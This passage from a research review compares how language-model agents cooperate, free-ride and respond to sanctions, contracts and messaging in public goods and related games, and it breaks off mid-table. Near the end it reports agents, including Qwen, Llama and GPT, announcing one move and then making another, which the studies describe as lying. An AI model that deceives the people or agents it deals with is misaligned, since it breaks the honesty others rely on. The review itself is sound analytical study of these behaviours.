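Another way to vary partners' behavior is to tell a model what they contributed. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, did this with Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. In the game, four players each received 20 tokens per round, and the marginal return was 0.4. Teo used a shorter version of the Zurich table, with eleven average contributions from 0 to 20 tokens, and asked for an answer 20 times at each average.

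The slope is the number of extra tokens a model gave for each extra token in the others' average:

| Model size | Slope, across five temperatures |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.12–0.23 |
| 7 billion | 0.25–0.34 |
| 32 billion | 0.47–0.70 |

The largest model matched others at least as closely as the average student in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment (slope 0.425). But over ten rounds of actual play, average contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round at every model size, while in the human data they fell by 0.91.

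Teo explains this with a theory of reasoning depth. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other players, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, and so on. On this account, the type of game sets a model's depth, and the model keeps that depth throughout the game without revising its beliefs about its partners.

The 32-billion-parameter model's reaction to the end of the game fits this idea. It contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens in games without a fixed end than in games with one. But when Teo told it which round was the last, it kept contributing as usual at all but one temperature. The smaller models contributed about the same with or without a fixed end. Teo did not vary the multiplier, so the study shows how the models react to partners and to the type of ending, but not to payoffs.

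Rising contributions are weaker evidence for fixed depth, because a conditional cooperator's contributions can rise too. Suppose every player gives 6 tokens plus 0.57 times what the others gave in the previous round. If they start at 10 tokens, their contributions climb towards 14, although each player reacts to the others in every round. The average student added far less than 6 tokens, so the students' contributions fell. The slope alone therefore doesn't determine whether cooperation grows or declines. Teo's study is also a working draft about one older model family, and it cites a benchmark by Affonso (2026) in which other models did defect in the last round.

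Other models besides Qwen 2.5 also lack the human-like decline. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a game with the same group size, endowment and marginal return, and got usable results from eleven open-weight models. In the first round, eight of them contributed close to the human average of half the endowment. By the last round, none was close to the human figure of 15%. Seven models had increased their contributions, three hadn't changed and one had cut back. In the same setting, contributions from simulated players programmed as conditional cooperators fell from 48% to 7%.

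Qwen3-14B, one of the eight, gave exactly half its endowment in the first and last rounds of every run. Gemma 2 also started at half but ended at 99%. Their first-round contributions alone would not distinguish either model from a typical person.

### Three agents and three multipliers

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) varied the payoffs instead. Three agents running on the same model each chose whether to contribute 10 tokens or nothing in each of ten rounds. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, with prompts in English or Vietnamese.

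| Multiplier | Marginal return | Cost of contributing | Gain for each agent if all contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.37 | 6.3 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 2.9 | 0.97 | 0.3 | 19 |

All three models contributed more at higher multipliers, in both languages and in most rounds. They therefore responded to payoffs, but not as purely selfish agents would. Because the agents knew that round ten was the last, a selfish group would in theory contribute nothing at any of these multipliers. Cooperation started at roughly 40–60% and then declined, more quickly with Vietnamese prompts.

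Huynh and colleagues did not measure how agents responded to their partners. They found that the three agents chose the same action more often as the game went on, but this would also happen if the agents ignored each other and each became less likely to contribute. Three independent agents make the same choice 25% of the time if each has a 50% chance of contributing, and 73% of the time if each has a 10% chance.

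They also trained a classifier to recognise strategies in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate in every round, such a classifier can't distinguish an unconditional cooperator from a tit-for-tat player, because both make the same moves. The paper also describes its results inconsistently. It reports that Llama 3.1 405B's most common strategy, at 46.5%, was to repeat successful moves and change unsuccessful ones, but its conclusion describes the same model as frequently using the strategy of always defecting.

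### How prompts and stated goals change the results

Huynh and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own payoff, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues did the same, so an agent that defects may just be following instructions. The people in the network experiment earned money for their points, but nobody told them how much to care about their neighbours' earnings.

The prompt for the language models on the network also said that their neighbours were human, though they were actually copies of the same model or coin-flippers. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that this statement substantially changed the models' behaviour, so the response curves show how Llama 4 plays when told that it is playing with people. The prompt called the two choices green and brown to make the models less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma.

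The personality an agent is told to adopt can affect its choices more than the payoffs do. When Huynh and colleagues told agents to be selfish, GPT-4o never contributed, Mistral contributed about 1% of the time and Claude about 2%. With cooperative personalities, switching from English to Vietnamese changed cooperation by up to 29 percentage points.

Bin Tareaf tested such effects more systematically. Changing what the prompt told the models, including their personality or how to reason, had a significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons. Presenting the same information differently had a significant effect in only 8 of 71, but some of those effects were large. In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order of the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points.

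Changing the payoffs so that familiar behaviour no longer benefits a model can help show whether it is responding to the game or repeating something it has learned. Bin Tareaf did this by making cooperation the better choice in every round of the prisoner's dilemma. Three of ten models still defected in the final round, although they had nothing to gain from it.

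## Reasoning models that free-ride, and four mechanisms meant to restore cooperation

In Bin Tareaf's test, one small model almost stopped cooperating when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Reasoning models do this without being asked, because their developers have trained them to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several reasoning models with ordinary chat models in a repeated public goods game. Two of the reasoning models free-rode more than half the time.

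### A choice between two groups

Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined either a sanctioning group, whose members could reward or punish each other after seeing what everyone had contributed, or a sanction-free group. The design comes from an experiment with people by Gürerk and colleagues (2006).

Each agent then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pool, which was multiplied by 1.6. Every agent also received another 20 tokens. Agents in the sanctioning group could spend these to reward or punish the others, and keep what was left. Each token spent on a reward gave the target 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3.

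If everyone contributed fully and nobody punished, each agent would earn 52 tokens per round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed or punished. With all seven agents in one group, the marginal return is 0.23, so an agent gains 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20. The marginal return is higher in smaller groups, and an agent alone in its group gains by contributing because it gets back 1.6 tokens for each one it puts in.

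Agents saw what everyone had done in the last five rounds, but their ID numbers changed every round, so they couldn't track a particular partner. The prompts contained no instruction to cooperate or to maximise their own earnings.

### Four patterns over 15 rounds

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted an agent as free-riding when it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. They tested o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort.

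| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | In sanctioning group | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
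| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |

The four ordinary models became more cooperative over time, and free-riding stayed below 1% in each. In groups of o1-mini, contributions fell to zero and agents left the sanctioning group. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini kept contributing around 10 tokens whatever happened. Groups of o1-preview and of o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperation and defection, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run of each, compared with five for the other models.

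Models that joined the sanctioning group more often tended to contribute more, with some exceptions. GPT-4o mini spent four in ten rounds in the group without sanctions but contributed more than GPT-4o, and o3-mini at medium effort was always in the sanctioning group but contributed only about half its tokens.

### Who pays for rewards and punishments

The people in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. All the language models rewarded more often than they punished, with punishment-to-reward ratios from almost zero for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini at high effort.

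A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. This explains why Llama contributed 5 tokens more than GPT-4o and still earned less. Without any punishment, Llama's contributions would have given each agent about 51.2 tokens per round. Each agent earned 4.4 less than that, which corresponds to slightly more than one punishment token per agent per round. By the same calculation, punishment reduced each high-effort o3-mini agent's earnings by more than 10 tokens per round, to less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

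As with Tang and colleagues' fines, an agent can gain by letting others pay for sanctions, which researchers call second-order free-riding. Suppose all seven agents are in the sanctioning group and one gains 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing. If each of the other six spends one token on punishing it, the free-rider loses 18 tokens and would have done better to contribute. If only five punish it, it loses 15 and is still better off free-riding. Once the free-rider starts contributing, every other agent gains about 4.6 tokens per round, whether or not that agent paid for the punishment.

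An agent can contribute all 20 tokens in every round and still be a second-order free-rider if it leaves the punishing to others. The agents' identifying numbers changed each round, so the others could not retaliate against such an agent later.

Rewards create the same temptation more often. To make up for a full contribution, an agent needs 16 extra reward tokens every round, or nearly three from each partner, whereas a credible threat of punishment costs nothing as long as everyone contributes. The ratio of punishments to rewards doesn't show how agents shared these costs, so a few agents in each group may have paid for most of the sanctions.

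### What the agents wrote

Each agent had to justify its decisions in writing, and GPT-4o sorted the justifications into 15 categories, sometimes assigning more than one to the same justification. For decisions about how much to contribute, arguments for cooperation appeared in 92% of the ordinary models' justifications and 28% of o1-mini's. Arguments for free-riding appeared in 28% of o1-mini's justifications and almost never in those of the ordinary models. One o1-mini agent in the sanction-free group described free-riding as the "optimal strategy to maximize personal gain", since nobody there could enforce cooperation.

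About 85% of the ordinary models' justifications mentioned maximising their own payoffs, compared with about half of o1-mini's. A Llama agent wrote that it wanted to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff", but these aims conflict in a group of seven. The agent added that a large contribution might earn it rewards, though it would need 16 extra tokens from them to break even. Some of the ordinary models' cooperation may come from misjudging how contributing affects their payoffs.

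The o1-mini agent was right about a single round. Over many rounds, though, seven selfish agents could sustain full contributions under the all-stop-for-good rule if the chance of another round is at least 0.56. The agent ruled this out because it assumed its partners would not respond. Its partners ran on the same model and may have made the same assumption about it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add, in their Alignment Forum summary of *Corrupted by Reasoning*, that reasoning models seemed quick to give up on cooperation after negative feedback such as punishment.

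A written justification may not match how a model reached its decision, and GPT-4o judged its own justifications as well as the other models'. The models' behaviour changed fairly little when the researchers varied the game, although they ran each variation only once. Llama contributed about 94% of its tokens whether the multiplier was 1.2, 1.6 or 2.5. The o1-mini model contributed least, 1.4 tokens, when the multiplier was highest. Describing the game as a community project reduced o1-mini's free-riding from 69% to 46%.

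### Does reasoning cause free-riding?

All the reasoning models in this experiment came from OpenAI, while the ordinary models came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The two groups differ in much more than reasoning, and all the models date from 2024 or early 2025. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that, across 38 games, cooperation differed by developer and model generation.

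The only comparison within one model is between o3-mini's three levels of reasoning effort. As effort increased, average contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, free-riding went from 7% to 0% to 30%, and earnings fell. There was only one run at high effort, so this is weak evidence in either direction, but it doesn't fit the simple claim that more reasoning means lower contributions.

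In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) also varied reasoning within one model, prompting GPT-4o to think step by step or to reflect on its answer in a public goods game. They then compared other models with and without built-in reasoning in six games. They conclude that reasoning reduces cooperation and the enforcement of norms. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning agents earned less. That would happen even if the reasoning agents didn't influence the others, because every agent that stops contributing lowers the group's total.

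More recent models defect in single rounds even without reasoning. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four social dilemmas, first as one-shot games, and tested Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Both versions almost always defected, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-30B. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but it free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train ordinary models on text written by reasoning models.

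This shows that a model can defect without reasoning, but the evidence is limited because only the non-reasoning version of Gemini answered directly. The prompts asked every other model to think step by step, including Qwen and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models. The prompts also told all the agents to maximise their own points, which in a single round means defecting. By this standard, GPT-4o's cooperation was partly a mistake, since it sometimes recognised that one action was always better and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

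In Jung and colleagues' repeated games, two of the three reasoning models cooperated much more with generous partners than with extortioners, but the ordinary models did not. Reasoning may mainly make a model more closely follow the incentives it identifies. Whether this lowers cooperation then depends on the game, the instructions and how many rounds ahead the model plans.

### A mixed population and a threshold

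Agents that consider only their next payoff do the most harm when a group has to invest before it gets anything back. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B in such a game. Qwen agents gradually began to free-ride and their groups stagnated, while Llama agents reached the stage where the public good produced returns. The paper attributes the difference to Qwen's stronger reasoning, but the models come from different developers, and neither is a reasoning model like o1.

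Mixed populations were more likely to escape the deadlock, and they could do so even if neither model influenced the other. Suppose five agents need 60 tokens between them. If all five give 3 tokens, they fall short, but if three give 18 and two give 3, they reach the target exactly. If each started with 20 tokens, the large contributors keep 2 and the small ones keep 17.

Messages between agents also helped when they contained exact numbers that others could check, but vague slogans helped much less. External incentives sometimes failed early on, when resources were scarce.

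### How the four mechanisms work

If agents free-ride because it is their best response, one remedy is to change the rules until cooperating is the best response. Tewolde and colleagues compared four such mechanisms among their six models, with the same instruction to maximise points. They used these games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0.
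- In the public goods game, three agents have 1 point each and the multiplier is 1.5. Each earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two agents each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points. Otherwise the agent with the lower number gets 2 more than that number and the other gets 2 less than it. Undercutting a partner by one pays until both name 2.
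- In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest more with a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Both get 10 points if they cooperate and 4 if they don't. If the first invests and the second keeps everything, they get 0 and 20.

Under repetition, agents keep the same partners and see the last three rounds. Each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another. In all of these games, that is more than enough to sustain cooperation if all agents stop cooperating for good after one defects. The threshold is highest in the trust game, at 62.5%, because the second agent gains 10 points by keeping everything once and then loses 6 in each later round.

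Under the reputation mechanism, agents also play repeatedly, but they get new, randomly chosen partners each round and see those partners' recent history. A fuller version also shows what the partners' earlier partners had done, and so on.

Under mediation, an agent can let a mediator choose its move. The mediator follows a published plan that depends on which agents have delegated. In the public goods game, a good plan is to contribute for everyone if all three agents delegate and for nobody otherwise, so that an agent that refuses to delegate can't free-ride on those that do.

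Under contracts, agents agree to pay each other amounts that depend on their actions. Suppose a contract entitles each contributor in the public goods game to 0.3 points from each of the other two agents. An agent that contributes loses 0.5 points but now receives 0.6, so contributing is the better choice whatever the others do. If all three contribute, the payments cancel out and each agent earns 1.5 points.

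The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, then voted for every proposal it approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won. Each agent could still decline to delegate to the winning mediator or to accept the winning contract.

### Results in mixed groups

Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The averages come from their paper, and the single-game columns show the payoffs they report for each game, rescaled the same way.

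| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partners' history only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
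| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

In theory, each of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish agents, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium under all of them, as in an ordinary repeated game. Contracts did best on average, but most of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game.

This is probably because a single refusal to delegate ends cooperation for all three agents under the mediator's all-or-nothing plan, while a contract in force gives each agent its own reason to contribute, whatever the others do. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, and a randomly chosen group of three includes at least one of them 70% of the time. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free-riding in every case, and agents usually accepted the winning contract.

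Contracts can also move points from one agent to another. Claude averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 available to each agent under full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's average is very uncertain (plus or minus 0.62), but an agent can apparently lose by taking part even when its group scores 0.88 as a whole.

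Repetition worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and poorly in the public goods game. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often free-rode in the first round of the public goods game, and only one in eight random groups of three has none of them. A single free-rider also wipes out the contributors' gain from cooperating, since two contributors grouped with one free-rider earn 1 point each, the same as if nobody had contributed. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who gradually switched to the models that earned more, average cooperation rose to 0.99 under repetition and fell to 0.02 without any mechanism.

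The agents usually justified their choices by self-interest under every mechanism, including when they cooperated. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, the same kind of argument led o1-mini to free-ride.

### Why cooperation fell when partners changed

Scores dropped from 0.587 under repetition to 0.321 or 0.227 under reputation. The same six models played under both mechanisms, so the drop comes from changing partners every round, not from mixing different models.

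With a fixed partner, an agent that retaliates can restore that partner's cooperation and benefit from it. When partners change, the benefit goes to whoever meets the defector next. Retaliating also puts a defection on the agent's own record, so later partners may refuse to cooperate with it. An agent that cooperates with everybody avoids that risk and leaves retaliation to others, which makes it a second-order free-rider.

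Bad records can spread quickly when agents change partners. In a hypothetical example, ten agents play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. One always defects, and the other nine cooperate unless their partner's record shows a defection. With fixed pairs, the defector ruins cooperation only in its own pair. With new pairs each round, its partner in the second round sees its record and defects, so two agents now have bad records. In the third round, both can meet agents with clean records, who defect against them, bringing the number of bad records to four. By the end of the fourth round, up to eight of the ten agents have a defection on record, although seven of them defected only because of their partners' records.

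The models cooperated less when they had the fuller history, even though it should prevent such chains of defection by letting an agent see that its partner had defected only against a defector. The three-round limit may be part of the reason, since the defection that started a chain soon drops out of view. A fuller history also contains more defections, so an agent that reacts to any defection it sees will defect more often. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way the prompt presented it, was hard for the models to use.

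The models also gave each other little reason to build a good record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, as a reputation system requires, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Under reputation, 58% of their justifications mentioned concern about other agents' intentions, and reciprocity did not appear. Apart from the two Gemini versions, the models also free-rode or undercut their partners in 50% to 100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma.

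In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues also varied how much history the agents saw and how likely another round was. Under reputation, agents did best with only two rounds of history, scoring 0.49 when they saw just their partners' history and 0.54 with the fuller version. They also cooperated more when the chance of another round was 70% than at 80%, although a shorter future should give them less reason to protect their records. Neither setting made much difference with fixed partners. *The Memory Curse* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that longer recall reduces cooperation in repeated games too, including a three-player public goods game with the same multiplier of 1.5. Tewolde and colleagues tried only two to four rounds of history, which may have been too few to show that effect with fixed partners.

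## Mixed groups that can talk: one free-rider, two free-riders and misread announcements

Contracts and mediators bind the agents that accept them, but ordinary messages don't. Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and doesn't bind the sender. In a single round of the public goods game, cheap talk should make no difference to a selfish agent, because free-riding earns the most whatever the others have promised. It can matter in a repeated game, where full contribution and no contribution can both be equilibria and the agents need some way to settle on one.

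According to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), communication is one of the strongest aids to cooperation between people in social dilemmas. It can also help language models coordinate. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), four different models played a stag hunt, in which cooperating is each player's best choice if everyone else cooperates. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% when each agent could send a single word. But in a public goods game, unlike a stag hunt, an agent has a reason to break its promise even when the others cooperate.

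### Six model families, with and without talk

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in the Hierarchical Game. Five agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a marginal return of 0.32. Depending on the condition, they can also send public or private messages, or they have a manager who rewards and punishes. Ordinary agents see only the group's total, and the prompt tells them to maximise their own earnings.

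Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so giving 1 token counts the same as giving 20. The table therefore shows the average contribution in brackets. All of these groups ran on a single model and had no manager. Two experiments included the same condition without talk.

| Model | No talk, first experiment | No talk, second experiment | Public messages | Public and private messages |
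|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% (10.0) | 100% (10.0) | 100% (20.0) | 100% (19.9) |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% (9.95) | 99.5% (9.95) | 100% (12.4) | 100% (10.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% (12.0) | 55.5% (5.6) | 99.5% (15.0) | 93% (18.5) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% (8.4) | 97% (9.7) | 100% (15.1) | 100% (15.1) |
| Grok 3 | 16% (1.5) | 4.5% (0.4) | 95% (19.0) | 95% (19.0) |
| Qwen Plus | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 55.5% (5.3) | 62% (5.7) |

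Claude's cooperation rate was 100% whether or not it could talk, but it contributed twice as much when it could. Grok looks like a free-rider in the first two columns, but with both kinds of message it gave almost twice as much as GPT-4o did.

In the two columns without talk, Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in the other, while DeepSeek's rate differed by 33 points in the opposite direction. The paper's main text gives five trials per setup, but its appendix gives two to five. With so few trials, a difference of 30 or 40 points for Gemini or DeepSeek could be chance.

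This weakens Seyedin and colleagues' conclusion that private talk can be worse than silence. Gemini's cooperation rate fell from 55.5% without talk to 31.5% with private messages only, but that drop is smaller than the gap between its no-talk rates in the two experiments. The gains from talk for Grok and Qwen are much larger and more reliable, since both models rarely or never cooperated without talk in either experiment.

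Qwen's promises were less reliable than its cooperation rate might suggest. When agents could send both kinds of message, about 20% of its messages containing a promise didn't match what it then gave, and with public messages only, 34% didn't. It isn't clear what about talking raised contributions. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) separates the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any text at all, but the Hierarchical Game has no such control.

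### Mixed groups with a manager

Seyedin and colleagues then formed groups of five from the six models, leaving out a different model each time. The agents elected a manager every five rounds. The manager saw everyone's contribution and could spend its own earnings on punishment and rewards, up to 10 tokens on each per round. Each token spent took 3 tokens from the target if used as punishment, or gave it 3 if used as a reward.

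An agent gains 13.6 tokens by contributing nothing instead of everything, so 5 tokens of punishment are enough to make free-riding unprofitable. The manager can punish two free-riders this much at once, but not three.

All six mixed groups cooperated 99–100% of the time, with average contributions between 14.85 and 19.85 tokens. Qwen had given nothing in all-Qwen groups that couldn't talk, but when the other four models were cooperative, it cooperated in every round and gave 18.96 tokens on average. Seyedin and colleagues take this as evidence that the majority's norm had spread to Qwen, and compare it to conditional cooperation in people.

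A manager can get the same result from Qwen without cooperative co-workers. When Seyedin and colleagues put four Qwen workers under a manager running on Claude, Grok or GPT-4o, these groups cooperated 91–95% of the time. A group of only Grok and Qwen agents with an elected manager reached 88%. Even groups of five Qwen agents, with a Qwen manager, cooperated 88.5–96.5% of the time in an experiment on what agents believe about their partners. (In another experiment the range was 56–76%, although the two conditions differed mainly in a sentence about who the partners were.)

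The manager's model affected how much the workers gave. Four Claude workers under a Qwen manager all cooperated but gave only 10 tokens each, compared with almost 20 under a Grok manager.

### Mixed groups without a manager

To separate the effect of peers from that of the manager, Seyedin and colleagues reran the same mixes without a manager. They also added a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent. All of these groups could send public and private messages, and each had only two trials.

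| Group | Usual free-riders in it | Cooperation | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models except Qwen | Grok | 99.5% | 18.2 |
| Four Claude, one Qwen | Qwen | 99.5% | 19.5 |
| All except Grok | Qwen | 85.5% | 17.1 |
| All except Gemini | Grok and Qwen | 90% | 12.5 |
| All except DeepSeek | Grok and Qwen | 86.5% | 12.9 |
| All except GPT-4o | Grok and Qwen | 84% | 16.8 |
| All except Claude | Grok and Qwen | 80.5% | 12.9 |

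In every group with both Grok and Qwen, both models' contributions fell towards zero by round 20. When grouped with four Claude agents, Qwen contributed close to its full endowment throughout. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that cooperative peers can contain one free-rider but not two.

The group without Grok doesn't fit that conclusion. Qwen was its only usual free-rider, and the other four models all cooperated reliably when they could talk. The group's cooperation rate was 85.5%, so 29 of the 200 decisions across its two trials were contributions of zero. If the other four models always contributed, all 29 were among Qwen's 40 decisions. Qwen's average contribution would then be 5.5 tokens, about the same as in all-Qwen groups that could talk (5.7), so having four cooperative peers would have made no difference to how much it gave.

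It is unclear why Qwen would adopt the norm of four Claude agents but not that of four other cooperators. In the group without Grok, agents that gave anything contributed 20 tokens on average, so the others set as good an example as the Claude agents did. The agents also knew each other only by number. Private messages may explain the difference in Qwen's behavior, because Claude sent more of them than any other model (43 per 100 decisions, compared with 18 for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini). With two trials per group, the difference may also be due to chance.

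The evidence that two free-riders are too many is also weaker than it looks. The group without GPT-4o included both Grok and Qwen, yet it contributed an average of 16.8 tokens per member per round, almost as much as the group where Qwen was the only free-rider (17.1). The other three members could give at most 60 tokens per round between them, so Grok and Qwen must have averaged at least 12 each over the whole game, and the problems in these groups arose late.

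The results support a weaker claim than the paper makes. Qwen contributes more when it can talk and still more when a manager can punish it, and the presence of four Claude agents also seems to have an effect. Because every mixed group could talk, the experiment can't show how the peers' example alone affects Qwen. Testing this would require running the same groups without messages, or putting a Qwen agent in a group with four programs that always contribute.

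### How many free-riders a group can carry

"Containing" a free-rider can mean either that it starts to contribute, as Qwen did with the four Claude agents, or that it never changes and the others contribute anyway.

The payoffs limit the second kind. The Hierarchical Game has the same payoffs as the five-agent game in the Schelling diagram, so full contributors still gain if one member free-rides but lose if two do. If the group without Grok behaved as calculated above, Qwen earned about 42 tokens per round on average and the others about 27, so the others were exploited but still had a reason to keep contributing.

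In the groups with both Grok and Qwen, the other three agents would have been losing tokens once both stopped contributing. Seyedin and colleagues plot round-by-round contributions only for Grok and Qwen, so it is unclear whether the other three noticed and contributed less.

These limits assume that contributors give all their tokens. If they give less, the group can still carry the same number of free-riders, because gains and losses shrink together, but the contributors have less to lose. Three agents that each give 10 tokens alongside two free-riders lose only 0.4 tokens per round, which may be too little to make them stop contributing.

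### Three people and one bot, without talk

An experiment with people avoids some of these problems because its free-rider was a fixed program and nobody could talk. In *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) grouped three people with one bot and analysed the choices of 236 participants. Each player had 100 tokens per round for ten rounds, with a marginal return of 0.375. The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was an AI and others that it was a person. After each round, participants saw the group's total and their own payoff, but not who had given what.

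In a group of this kind, contributors can still gain when one member free-rides. If the three people give 40 tokens each and the bot gives nothing, each person ends the round with 105 tokens and the bot with 145. If nobody contributed, everyone would have 100.

The bot's strategy made little difference. In all conditions, people gave about 40–50 tokens at the start and about 30–40 by the end. People with a free-riding bot gave an estimated 1.1 tokens more than people with a bot that always contributed, but the margin of error runs from 4.5 tokens less to 6.7 more. The label made no significant difference either.

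That analysis understates a free-rider's effect. It also controls for what the others gave in the previous round, which includes the bot's contribution, so this control captures part of the bot's effect. People gave 0.14 tokens more for each extra token in the others' previous contribution. If this refers to the average of the other three players, replacing a full contributor with a free-rider lowers that average by 33 tokens, and each person's next contribution by about 5. Since people also tend to repeat what they did last time, the effect would build up to about 7 tokens over many rounds.

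That effect is still small compared with the change in the bot's contribution from 100 tokens to zero. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the two other people in each group diluted the bot's influence, and that participants found it hard to react to the bot because they saw only totals. In Zurich, Fischbacher and Gächter's average student planned to give 0.425 tokens for each token the others gave, about three times the response here. But those students were asked directly what they would give at each level of the others' contributions, while the people here had to react to a total during a game.

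The analysis also treats participants as independent, although three people shared each group and saw the same totals. The study therefore had roughly 80 separate groups, about 26 for each type of bot, so its true margins of error are probably wider than reported. About 19% of participants doubted that their group was as described, but excluding them didn't change the main results.

Together with the theory, this suggests that one free-rider doesn't necessarily end a group's cooperation quickly when nobody can see who it is. A bot that gave 100 tokens every round didn't stop the decline, so the evidence doesn't support the idea that good examples raise contributions.

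### Splitting the bill

Messages can also leave a cooperative agent worse off if it believes promises that others don't intend to keep. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agents Lie* that this happened to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick when it played with GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6.

Their clearest case is the diner's dilemma, in which five diners agree to split the bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. The cheap dish costs $2 and is worth $5 to the diner, and the expensive one costs $8 and is worth $10. Switching to the expensive dish gives a diner $5 more enjoyment and adds only $1.20 to its share of the bill, but it also adds $1.20 to everyone else's share.

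| Other diners ordering cheap | Payoff if you order cheap | Payoff if you order expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.80 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 4.40 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 5.60 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 6.80 |

This social dilemma has the same structure as the public goods game, with ordering the cheap option in place of contributing, but a single free-rider does much more harm. If one diner orders the expensive option, the four who order the cheap one get $1.80 each, less than the $2 they would get if all five ordered the expensive one.

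Each game lasted ten rounds, and each condition had 20 trials. In every round, agents first wrote a private plan for what they would do and what they would announce. They then announced their orders one after another before placing them. Afterwards they saw everyone's orders and payoffs and rated their trust in each of the others from 1 to 5.

In same-model groups, Llama agents ordered cheap dishes almost every time and earned $2.99 on average, while GPT and Claude agents ordered expensive ones and earned $2.00. Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements by announcing expensive dishes and then ordering cheap ones, and GPT agents broke 97% by doing the reverse. The rate of broken announcements therefore doesn't distinguish cooperators from free-riders.

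### What happened to Llama in mixed groups

The table shows average payoffs per round when Llama was in the minority. All diners split the bill equally, so anyone who orders the expensive meal ends the round exactly $5 ahead of anyone who orders the cheap one. The last two columns show how often each side ordered the cheap meal, calculated from the payoffs using this difference.

| Group | Llama's payoff | Others' payoff | Llama ordered cheap | Others ordered cheap |
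|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama announcing first, four GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 | 31% | 0% |
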